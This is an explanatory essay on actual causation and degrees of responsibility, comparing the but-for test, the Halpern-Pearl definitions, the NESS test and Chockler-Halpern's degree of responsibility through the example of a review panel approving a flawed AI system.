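# Actual causation and degrees of responsibility when several reviewers could have prevented a harm

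## When several reviewers approve and harm follows

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, as when a lightning strike caused a forest fire. General claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, are not claims about actual causation. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study actual causation largely because moral and legal responsibility depend on it. A satisfactory definition has been hard to find, and *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) puts the number of papers that propose or criticize one in the hundreds. Some of the hardest cases are those in which several people each had a chance to prevent a harm and none of them took it.

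Suppose that a company wants to release an AI system and that a panel of five reviewers has to pass it first. A reviewer can be a person, a body such as a safety board, or another AI system, so long as its judgment can affect whether the release goes ahead. Each reviewer either approves, which lets the system pass, or blocks, which is a vote against it. The system has a flaw. All five approve, the company releases it, and the flaw injures a user. How much any one vote mattered depends on how the company counts blocks:

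- Under rule A, one block stops the release. This is unanimous sign-off.
- Under rule B, three blocks stop it, as in an ordinary majority vote.
- Under rule C, only five blocks stop it, so a single approval is enough. A developer who can take a rejected system to the next reviewer, and the next, until someone agrees is working under rule C.

After the injury, each reviewer offers the excuse that their block alone would have changed nothing. Under rule A this is false, because any one of them could have stopped the release. Each was pivotal, meaning that a change in that reviewer's choice alone would have changed the outcome. Under rule B the excuse is true, because stopping the release required three blocks. It is also true under rule C, which required five.

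Under rules B and C, the excuse is true for all five reviewers at once. Any three of them would have stopped the release under rule B by blocking it together, yet each of the three can truthfully say that blocking it alone would have been useless. The excuse also depends on what colleagues did, and hardly at all on how well the reviewer worked. If two others had blocked the release under rule B, a third reviewer's approval would have decided the matter, even if that reviewer had done nothing differently.

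Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, describe a broader version of this problem in the development of safety-critical AI, where data suppliers, engineers, managers and regulators all contribute to the result. They call it the "problem of many hands", Dennis Thompson's term for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to settle who is responsible. In a real organization, part of the difficulty is finding out who did what. In the five-reviewer panel, everyone knows the votes and the rule, but it is still hard to settle who is responsible.

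### Four senses of "responsible"

The excuse, even when true, answers only one of the charges people might have in mind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different charges with a story, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because he caused it. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was sane.

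*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart and separates four senses of responsibility. Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a reviewer's duty to check the system, which exists before anything has gone wrong. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Negligence, for example, requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility, on this account, requires that the person was a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty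 or of a standard of care that others can expect.

A reviewer on the panel can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Under rule A, a reviewer who read everything and approved in reliance on forged test results was a cause of the injury but deserves little blame. A reviewer who never opened the file neglected a duty under all three rules, even though under rule C blocking would not have prevented the injury.

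Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either. Ryan and colleagues point out that vicarious liability is an exception in law, since an employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's wrong without having helped cause it. Porter and colleagues also assume that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise. If one of the five reviewers is an AI system, its approval can be a cause of the injury like any other approval, but the duty to check and any blame must rest with people and institutions.

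The formal measures of responsibility concern the causal sense. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a "degree of responsibility" of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent's choice. Despite its name, it measures only causal involvement, regardless of whether the agent had a duty to act.

### The but-for test

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened, if everything else were left to unfold. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) traces the idea back at least to David Hume and calls the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which are civil cases about wrongful injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is also the dominant explicit test in criminal law, and it is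 appealing because people care whether a defendant made a difference to the outcome.

A reviewer who offers the excuse that the injury would have happened anyway is applying the but-for test to their own approval. All five approvals are but-for causes of the injury under rule A, but none of them is under rules B and C. The flaw is a but-for cause under every rule, since there would have been no injury without it. Under rules B and C, the test therefore traces the injury to whoever built the flaw into the system, but not to any of the five reviewers whose job was to catch it. This result is one form of what writers on AI call a responsibility gap. In the sense that matters for the panel, the gap is that a harm has occurred and no individual reviewer is responsible for it under a given definition.

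The but-for test fails in two kinds of case. The first is overdetermination, where there were more contributions than the outcome needed, so no single one was a but-for cause. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The unanimous vote under rules B and C is another example.

In preemption, one process brings about the outcome and cuts off another that would have done so. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Her throw fails the but-for test only because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The panel would also be a case of preemption if the reviewers voted in turn under rule C and the company released the system at the first approval. The other four approvals would come after the release, and all five would fail the but-for test.

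The test is also hard to apply in simpler cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who destroys the life preserver on a tug, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Even if the life preserver had been there, it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to throw it, or thrown it far enough and in time. Similarly, the company might have overruled a reviewer's block. The test's result may also depend on what we imagine in place of the act. A reviewer who did not approve might have blocked, abstained, or asked for another month of testing, and these alternatives need not lead to the same outcome.

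### A failure to block

If the reviewers did anything wrong, it was failing to block the system. A failure to act is called an omission, and whether omissions can be causes at all is an old dispute. It is also not always clear what counts as an omission. One reviewer might sign an approval form while another lets the deadline for objections pass, and the system is released either way, though only the first reviewer has done something. Halpern and Hitchcock raise a similar doubt about whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has performed an act or has only not breathed.

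For the purpose of working out what would have happened, one can set the doubt aside and treat the omission as a variable with two values, like any other. Halpern and Hitchcock do this for a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather and whose neighbor does not water her flowers. The flowers die if the weather is hot and nobody waters them, or in symbols:

death = hot × (1 − watered)

Write "flaw" for "hot" and "blocked" for "watered", and this is the panel with a single reviewer.

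Halpern and Hitchcock find four positions among philosophers on whether the neighbor's inaction caused the flowers to die. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that they are causes in cases like this one. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status. Sarah McGrath holds that the answer depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers. All these philosophers can accept the same equation. Lewis and Schaffer's position has the awkward consequence that every other neighbor who did not water the flowers is also a cause, even those nobody asked. The corresponding worry for the panel is that everyone in the building who might have raised an alarm also counts as a cause.

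McGrath's view avoids this by appealing to a duty to check or intervene. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) gives a small example of how a formal theory can include duty. A flower lives if either the gardener or the queen waters it, and neither does. This is rule A with two reviewers, because one act of prevention would have been enough, and both omissions pass the but-for test. Most people would name only the gardener. The equation treats the two alike, but the paper gets that verdict by giving each variable a default value that reflects duty: the gardener waters and the queen does not.

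Duty therefore separates a reviewer's omission from a bystander's. It is less help inside the panel, where all five are gardeners.

### The panel as a structural model

A structural model is a set of variables with equations that say how each is determined by the others, and its use is to compute what would have happened under a change. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, trace such equations to the work of Sewall Wright in the 1920s and credit the now influential framework to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the panel the variables are these:

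- F is 1 if the system has a flaw and 0 if it does not.
- V1 to V5 are the votes; each is 1 if that reviewer approves and 0 if that reviewer blocks.
- R is 1 if the company releases the system and 0 if it does not. Under rule A, R = 1 when V1 + V2 + V3 + V4 + V5 = 5. Under rule B, R = 1 when the sum is at least 3, and under rule C when it is at least 1.
- H is 1 if harm follows, with the equation H = F × R.

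A background (exogenous) variable, whose value the model takes as given, covers everything that led the developers to leave the flaw in and each reviewer to vote as they did. In the actual case, F and all five votes are 1, so R = 1 and H = 1.

Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. If an executive ships the system over the panel's objections, R becomes 1 and the votes stay as they were. To find out what would have happened had reviewer 1 blocked, one deletes the equation for V1, writes V1 = 0 in its place, and solves the rest again. The sum of the votes falls to 4, which gives H = 0 under rule A and H = 1 under the other two rules. Doing the same for larger numbers of blocks gives the value of H for a flawed system in every case:

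| Number of blocks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If one reviewer changes their mind, the panel moves one column left or right, so a reviewer is pivotal only where neighboring cells show different outcomes.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that explaining causation with equations that already contain causal information is not circular, because the equations describe what would happen under every possible intervention but leave open what caused what on a given occasion. Settling that requires a further definition. For example, in *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl say that an event can be an actual cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables.

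Any verdict depends on the model. In the equations above, the reviewers vote independently. Suppose instead that reviewers 2 and 3 copy reviewer 1, so that V2 = V1 and V3 = V1. Setting V1 to 0 now sets V2 and V3 to 0 as well, which leaves only two approvals and stops the release under rule B. Reviewer 1's excuse, which was true in the first model, is therefore false in this one. Reviewer 4's excuse is still true.

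Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better, which lawyers already argue about. In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock add that once someone has chosen the variables, the facts determine which equations are right, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective. The panel model has no variable for a manager who gave the reviewers one afternoon to read the file, so no calculation with it could identify that manager as a cause.

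### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal proofs show what follows from a given definition in a given model. For instance, they can establish that one reviewer blocking alone under rule B would not change the outcome. They cannot establish whether the real panel worked as the equations describe, or whether the definition captures anything that should matter to a victim or a judge.

Court decisions provide an outside check on the definitions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, judges have no philosophical position to defend, and their conclusions have real consequences. But law varies from place to place, and liability rules serve purposes such as compensation and deterrence, so a judgment against a defendant is imperfect evidence that the defendant was a cause. Moral argument can address cases that no court has heard, but it needs premises about fairness that an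 opponent may reject.

Experiments show how people actually assign causes and blame, and how they behave when others share a decision. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey drawing on more than 250 publications on explanation, Miller (2017) reports that people pick one or two causes from a great many and that cognitive biases influence the choice. So if most subjects in an experiment excuse a reviewer, that does not show they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt, for this reason, that responsibility should depend on common opinion about causes.

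Researchers can rerun a panel of AI agents with one vote switched and see how the others respond, which is nearly impossible with a human committee. The results are direct evidence about whether the votes are independent. However, they hold for particular models given particular instructions, and if Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems have no duties, these results cannot settle who deserves blame.

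Documents and incident reports are the best source for the facts that a model needs, such as which rule was in force, who voted and what the file contained. But they can be misleading. A written policy may state rule A in a company where managers routinely overrule a single objection, and an incident report may omit the word "cause" on purpose. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that investigators of patient-safety incidents should not use the word at all, because of its association with blame, so its absence from such a report does not show that the investigators found no cause.

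## How actual causes are defined

Under rule B, none of the five reviewers' approvals is a cause by the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl also use this test, but they apply it under a contingency, with some other variables set to chosen values. If two colleagues had blocked the system, a third reviewer's decision would have determined the outcome, so that reviewer's approval is a candidate for an actual cause.

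The difficulty is deciding which contingencies to allow. If a definition allows them all, Billy's throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking even though Suzy's rock broke it, because the breaking would have depended on Billy's throw if Suzy hadn't thrown. Three definitions restrict the contingencies differently: the original from 2001, an updated one from 2005, and a modified one that Halpern published alone in 2015.

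### The three conditions

M is a structural model, and u gives the values of its background variables. Together, M and u determine what actually happened. X = x is the possible cause being tested, for example V1 = 1, and φ is the outcome, for example H = 1. X can also stand for several variables. The formula (M, u) ⊨ φ means φ is true in that model with those background values, and [X ← x′]φ means φ would be true if someone set X to x′. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

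X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3. AC1 requires that the event and the outcome both happened, written as (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. AC3 requires that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without AC3, dropping a match and sneezing would together be a cause of a forest fire.

The versions differ only in AC2. The original, in *Causes and Explanations*, divides the variables other than the background ones into two groups. Z contains X and, roughly, whatever lies on the path from X to the outcome, while W contains the rest. There must be some such division, some other value x′ for X and some setting w for W that satisfy two clauses:

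- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W set to w, changing X removes the outcome.
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values. With W set to w and X left alone, the outcome still happens, even if one puts any of the variables on the path back to the values they really had.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) requires X to be enough for the outcome through the process that actually occurred, rather than through one that the contingency made possible.

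The updated definition strengthens AC2(b) by requiring the outcome to hold even when one applies only part of the contingency. The clause becomes [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, drops AC2(b) and narrows AC2(a). Under the new AC2(a), W must be held at its actual values w* and can no longer be given new ones: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ. This makes AC2(b) redundant, because setting both X and W to their actual values changes nothing, so φ still holds.

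If W is empty, AC2(a) is the but-for test. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition. Under rule A, each of the five approvals is a but-for cause of the injury, so each is a cause under all three.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The simplest model of the rock-throwing case has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = 1 if either child throws. In this naive model, both throws are causes under the original and updated definitions, because whether the bottle shatters depends on either throw once the other is set to 0. The equation is symmetric in ST and BT, so no definition applied to this model could distinguish the two throws. The model would fit equally well if both rocks had struck at the same instant.

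A better model adds the variables SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). SH is 1 if Suzy throws. BH is 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The bottle shatters if SH or BH is 1.

| Setting | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened: ST = 1, BT = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST = 0, BT = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST = 1, BT = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST = 0, BT = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
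| ST = 0, BT = 1, BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, so under the original definition one sets BT to 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, which satisfies AC2(a). If she does throw, it shatters, even when SH or BH is restored to its actual value, which satisfies AC2(b).

The same test for Billy's throw sets ST to 0. The bottle then survives if he does not throw, so AC2(a) holds for him too. But AC2(b) requires that the bottle shatter when Billy throws and Suzy does not, even with BH put back to 0, and the last row of the table shows that it does not. Billy's throw therefore fails AC2(b), and no other contingency makes it a cause. His throw can matter only if Suzy's rock misses and BH is free to vary, and then putting BH back to 0 saves the bottle.

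The modified definition uses the last row differently. With BH held at its actual value of 0, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw does not save the bottle, because Suzy's rock still hits and holding variables at their actual values cannot make it miss.

All of this depends on the model having a variable that shows whose rock did the damage. In his 2014 review, Halpern compares this variable to evidence in court, where a lawyer shows which gunman killed a victim by pointing to the side on which the bullet entered.

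### What each revision repaired

The original definition handled overdetermination and the Billy case, but Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where it gave the wrong result. In their example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. A's loading should not be a cause of the death, because nobody fired that gun. But under the contingency that B shoots and C does not, the death depends on A's loading, and both original clauses hold.

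The 2005 update blocks this by testing parts of the contingency separately. If C doesn't shoot but B acts as he actually did, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the stronger AC2(b) is not met. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) add that the update gives more intuitive results when programmers look for the part of a program that made it violate its specification.

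The 2015 revision addressed a longer list of complaints. One of them, which Halpern takes from Weslake, concerns a lamp with three switches that can each be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, but the older definitions also count A's position as a cause, because if B had been at 1, moving A from 1 to 0 would have left no two switches matching and turned the lamp off. The modified definition does not allow that contingency, since B was not at 1.

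The modified definition is also easier to apply by computer. If someone claims that a single event was a cause and names the variables to hold fixed and the alternative value, a computer can check the claim quickly. Under the older versions, the computer may also have to check AC2(b) for every subset of variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable.

None of this proves that the latest version is right. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is "the right one". He hopes only to show that his is useful.

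### The panel under rule B

We can test whether reviewer 1's approval is a cause under the original definition by putting V2 and V3 in W and setting both to 0, so that reviewers 2 and 3 block. If reviewer 1 also blocks, only two approvals remain and nobody is hurt, so AC2(a) holds. If reviewer 1 approves, there are three approvals and the injury occurs. It still occurs if any other variable is returned to its actual value, so AC2(b) holds too. Reviewer 1's approval is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so are the other four. The updated definition gives the same result, because applying only one of the two imagined blocks leaves more approvals and the injury still occurs.

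The modified definition rules out the two imagined blocks because reviewers 2 and 3 in fact approved. Changing V1 alone leaves four approvals, and changing V1 and V2 leaves three, which is still enough for release. Changing any three votes stops the release, so the causes are sets of three approvals. There are ten such sets, and each reviewer's approval belongs to six of them. No single approval is a cause by itself, but Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause".

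This gives only weak formal support to a reviewer's excuse. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition, and he proves that any part of such a cause is itself a cause under both older versions. Unlike them, the modified definition distinguishes rule A, where each approval is a cause, from rule B, where three approvals together make up a cause. Grading such causes by how many other votes would have had to change is a further step.

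The versions differ more seriously over dissenters. In an example from Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and neither of B's voters is a cause of A's victory. The older definitions give a different result if there is also a candidate C who gets no votes. Under the contingency that eight of A's supporters switch to C, A has 9 votes, B has 2 and C has 8. If one of B's voters then switches to C as well, A only ties with C, so the older definitions count that person's vote for B as a cause of A's win. A review board that chooses among full release, limited release and no release has the same structure, so a reviewer who voted for no release could be a cause of the full release under the older definitions, but not under the modified one.

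The modified and older definitions also give different results when votes have unequal weight. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition. Under the older ones, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 0 and 100 kilograms, but not if those two amounts were its only options. A junior reviewer is in the smaller polluter's position when the chair's vote alone is enough to approve the release. Halpern says the right answer is unclear.

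The modified definition is also sensitive to the choice of model. Suppose the panel's model also records whether the release rested on exactly five, four or three approvals, using variables N5, N4 and N3, and that R = 1 if any of these is 1. All five reviewers approved, so N5 = 1 and the other two are 0. If N4 and N3 are held at 0 and reviewer 1 blocks, N5 becomes 0 and the release does not happen, so reviewer 1's approval is a cause by itself. Halpern defends the same result for a forest fire with a match and lightning, arguing that such variables belong in a model only if one cares how the fire came about. That is reasonable if a fire with two sources burns hotter, but less persuasive for a release that is identical on four approvals and on five.

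### The NESS test

Lawyers reached a similar idea without equations. Hart and Tony Honoré described the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Under rule B, the flaw and any three approvals are sufficient for the injury, but the flaw and only two approvals are not. Each of the five approvals is therefore a cause, as it is under the original and updated definitions.

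Wright's definition depends on what "sufficient" means. In his own example, Paula poisons Victoria's tea. Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, which would make Paula's act a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Victoria's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient, because someone who has drunk the poison either is alive when it takes effect and dies of it, or is already dead.

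His repair borrows from AC2(b). A set of events is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever the background conditions, and still does so after one adds any other events that actually occurred. Among the things that actually occurred is that Victoria did not live until the poison took effect and then die. Add that, and the poison no longer guarantees her death. The formal test then has four conditions:

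- NT1: every event in the set S actually occurred.
- NT2: S is strongly sufficient for the outcome.
- NT3: S without the event under test is not strongly sufficient.
- NT4: the event under test contains nothing superfluous.

Halpern shows that this version agrees with the updated definition on all the examples that he and Pearl had discussed, but the two can differ in other cases. Suppose officials would call off a vote in bad weather, and the weather is one of the background conditions. No set of votes guarantees a winner in every kind of weather, so even on a fine day the strict NESS test finds no cause of the result, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition uses only the actual weather. Halpern addresses this by requiring sufficiency only across a chosen range of background conditions.

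The table below compares the definitions for the panel. The NESS row counts only the approvals in the smallest sufficient set, with the flaw treated as given.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | each approval | no approval | no approval |
| Original and updated | each approval | each approval | each approval |
| NESS | each, in a set of five | each, in sets of three | each, on its own |
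| Modified | each approval | sets of three | one set of all five |

The NESS sets shrink from rule A to rule C while the modified definition's sets grow. The size of a NESS set is the number of approvals needed to release the system, and the size of a set under the modified definition is the number that would have had to change to stop it. These numbers are equal with five reviewers and a majority rule.

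### Too many omissions

A hospital has 100 doctors. The one assigned to a patient named Billy forgets to treat him, and Billy stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have given him the medicine. If the model has a variable for each doctor, each of the 100 omissions is a but-for cause of his illness. All three versions of AC2 accept every but-for cause, so none of them excludes the other 99 doctors' omissions.

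The problem is worse for a panel. Suppose any of 200 other employees could have stopped the release by reporting the flaw, but none did. Each employee's silence is then a but-for cause of the injury, while under rule B no reviewer's approval is. Under the modified definition, an accountant who never heard of the system is therefore a cause by himself, but a reviewer who approved it without reading it is only part of a cause.

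One reply is to leave the accountant out of the model, so that his silence becomes part of the background. That works until someone needs those variables for another purpose, such as the other patients the 99 doctors were treating. Halpern's more general reply is to rank contingencies by normality. In the 2008 paper he gives every possible world, meaning a complete assignment of values to the variables, a number that rises as the world becomes less normal. AC2(a) may then use a contingency only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. For the hospital the ranks are:

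- Rank 0: nobody is assigned to Billy and nobody treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor is assigned and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor is assigned and a different doctor treats him.

The actual world has rank 2. The world in which the assigned doctor does her job has rank 1, so her omission is a cause. A world in which one of the other 99 steps in has rank 3, so their omissions are not causes. Halpern considered requiring the contingency to be strictly more normal than the facts, but dropped this because, if all voting patterns are equally normal, it would mean that nobody who voted with the majority in a 6–5 election caused the result.

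A separate argument also supports adding something to the equations. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The drinker survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as a forest burns if there is lightning or a dropped match. The equations have the same form, so a definition that uses only equations has to treat the antidote and the match alike. Yet most people would call the match a cause of the fire and would not call the antidote a cause of the survival.

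### Reviewers who routinely approve

Appealing to normality works well for the accountant, whose job does not include reading safety files, but it is harder to apply to the reviewers. In the 2014 review, Halpern writes that an event can be normal because it happens often, conforms to morality, or follows an agreed convention. These criteria agree in the hospital example, since assigned doctors usually treat their patients and also ought to. They conflict on a panel that approves everything, because its reviewers rarely object even when they should.

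Suppose the five reviewers have approved every system put before them for years, including several flawed ones. Judged by frequency, a world in which even one of them blocks is less normal than what happened. No contingency then satisfies AC2(a), so none of the approvals is a cause. This holds even under rule A, where each approval is a but-for cause, because the normality restriction applies to the vote being tested as well as to the others. The definition therefore protects reviewers more the more habitually they approve, even though that habit is what an injured user would complain about.

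The result is the opposite if normality is judged by duty. If the norm is that a reviewer who receives a flawed system blocks it, a world with three blocks is more normal than the actual one, all five approvals are causes, and the accountant is not a cause. The law offers some support for ranking worlds this way. In Halpern's example, a court could judge a seat belt that falls short of the legal standard to be a cause of a death, regardless of the quality of other belts. A written review procedure could serve as the standard for a panel.

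So the reply works for reviewers who routinely approve, but only if duty overrides frequency. Giving weight to both is not enough, because the later version of the theory allows two worlds to be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other, and a contingency that is incomparable with the actual world does not count. A modeler who cannot decide whether habit or duty matters more may therefore find that no reviewer on the panel counts as a cause.

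Another gap arises under rule B when only reviewer 1 is assigned to check for the kind of flaw that did the damage, and reviewer 1 misses it. The original and updated definitions count that approval as a cause only by considering a contingency in which two colleagues block the system over a matter outside their assignment. If that makes the contingency less normal than one specialist's lapse, the specialist is not a cause either. The natural reply is that the others approved because the specialist did, but then the model must include equations that make their votes depend on the specialist's.

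Halpern concedes that normality gives the modeler a good deal of freedom, since a suitable ranking can defeat any causal claim. He hopes that psychological research on what people regard as normal will limit that freedom, and it may where people's norms agree. But when what people usually do differs from what they ought to do, someone still has to decide which one the ranking should follow. That decision seems to be a judgment about responsibility, made before the causal question is answered.

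### Interventions on things no agent controls

The verdict on Suzy depends on a world in which Billy throws and nothing gets in the way of his rock, yet it misses the bottle. The computer scientists Christel Baier, Florian Funke and Rupak Majumdar object that the Halpern-Pearl definition may intervene on things no agent controls, such as whether Billy's rock hits (BH). Billy can decide whether to throw, but neither child can decide that an accurate, unobstructed throw will miss. If the aim is to hold agents responsible, it seems odd to rely on a change that none of them could have made. Baier, Funke and Majumdar's own measure starts from what agents can prevent.

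The best reply is that a contingency was never meant to represent a choice open to someone. *Causes and Explanations* describes it as the breakdown of a mechanism, which an analyst imagines in order to isolate one route to the outcome from the others. Lightning can cause a fire although nobody controls lightning, and a definition limited to agents' choices would exclude such causes. An analyst can identify the causes first and consider control later, when asking who should be held responsible for them. This seems right as a defense of the definition of causation, but it is weaker as a defense of measuring an agent's responsibility by counting the imagined changes, because no agent could have made some of them.

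Under the updated definition, we can rule out the strange world as abnormal and Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because we can instead consider a world in which Billy does not throw. The modified definition does not allow this substitute. Without the strange world, Suzy's throw alone fails AC2, and the smallest set that passes consists of both throws, so Billy's throw becomes part of a cause.

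When the five reviewers vote at the same time, the objection has little force, because testing whether an approval was a cause under any of the three versions involves only changing votes or holding them fixed, and reviewers control their votes. The objection applies again if they vote in turn under rule C and the company releases the system at the first approval. If the model includes a variable for whether the company acted on each reviewer's approval, the case has the same structure as the rocks and the bottle, and the first reviewer's approval caused the release while the other four did not. Under the original definition, we get this result by supposing that the other four had blocked, as they could have done, but under the modified definition we have to suppose that the company received four approvals, any one of them sufficient under its own rule, and acted on none.

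## The degree of responsibility, computed by counting changes

Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, each of the five approvals is a cause of the injury, even though one block would have stopped the release under rule A, while all five reviewers would have had to block it under rule C. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility to distinguish such cases. In their election example, each person who votes for Mr. B is a cause of his victory over Mr. G whether he wins 11 to 0 or 6 to 5, but a single vote seems to matter more in the closer election.

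### The definition

The definition builds on the original version of AC2, in which a contingency may keep some variables at their actual values and give others new ones. Let k be the number that get new values, in whichever permitted contingency makes that number smallest. If X = x is a cause of the outcome, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and if X = x is not a cause, its degree is 0.

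A but-for cause needs no other changes, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. With one other change, the degree is 1/2, with two it is 1/3, and so on. The formula adds 1 to k because k does not include the change to X itself. Holding a variable at its actual value does not increase k, because k counts only new values.

In the 11–0 election, five of Mr. B's other voters would have to switch before any one vote for him decided the result. The tally would then be 6–5, and one more switch would make him lose. So k is 5, and each of his voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If he had won 6–5, each of his voters would have a degree of 1. If he had won 1001–0, the degree would be 1/501, since 500 others would have to switch first. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0 because their votes did not cause Mr. B's victory.

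### From elections to review panels

Suppose that a panel needs m blocks to stop a release, and that b reviewers actually blocked. Since the release went ahead, b is smaller than m. Take a reviewer who approved. Her vote decides the matter when exactly m − 1 of her colleagues block, because one more block then stops the release. As b colleagues have blocked already, m − 1 − b others would have to change their votes. With fewer changes than that, the panel would still be short of m blocks even if she blocked too. So k = m − 1 − b, and

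degree of each approver = 1/((m − 1 − b) + 1) = 1/(m − b)

The denominator is the number of additional blocks needed to prevent the release. Reviewers who blocked have a degree of 0, because changing a block to an approval could not have prevented the release.

| Votes | Blocks needed (m) | Blocks cast (b) | Degree of each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, all approve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule B, all approve | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
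| Rule B, one blocks | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rule B, two block | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rule C, all approve | 5 | 0 | 1/5 |

An approver under rule B may do the same thing in all three of its rows, but each colleague who objects raises her degree of responsibility. This increase does not depend on her ignoring a warning, since it would be just as large in a secret ballot, where she could not have known that anyone objected. Her knowledge affects only the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations she considered possible.

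The formula does not include the total number of reviewers. If every reviewer has a veto, each one who approves a flawed system has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether the panel has five members or fifty. Under majority rule with an odd number n of reviewers, m is (n + 1)/2, so a unanimous approval gives each reviewer a degree of 2/(n + 1). That is 1/3 for five reviewers, 1/6 for eleven and 1/11 for twenty-one. Adding reviewers therefore lowers each one's degree under majority rule, but not when they all have vetoes. A company that doesn't want its reviewers to be able to claim that their approval made little difference has a reason to give each of them a veto.

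The same arithmetic gives the opposite result when a panel refuses a sound system and people go without something useful. If b reviewers blocked and b is at least m, a blocker's vote becomes decisive once b − m other blockers change their votes, so each blocker's degree of responsibility is 1/(b − m + 1). When all five block, the degree is 1/5 under rule A, 1/3 under rule B and 1 under rule C. Giving everyone a veto raises each reviewer's degree of responsibility for harmful releases and lowers it for unanimous refusals, so the choice of rule depends partly on which mistake the company fears more.

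Chockler and Halpern also use the measure in engineering, where a low degree is usually desirable. If a program must eventually do something and does it at only one point in its run, that point has a degree of 1. If the program does it at three points, each has a degree of 1/3, and the requirement is still met if any two fail. A designer who wants a fault-tolerant system therefore avoids components with a high degree. On the panel under rule C, however, the same redundancy protects the release of a flawed system, which would have gone ahead even if any four of the reviewers had done their jobs.

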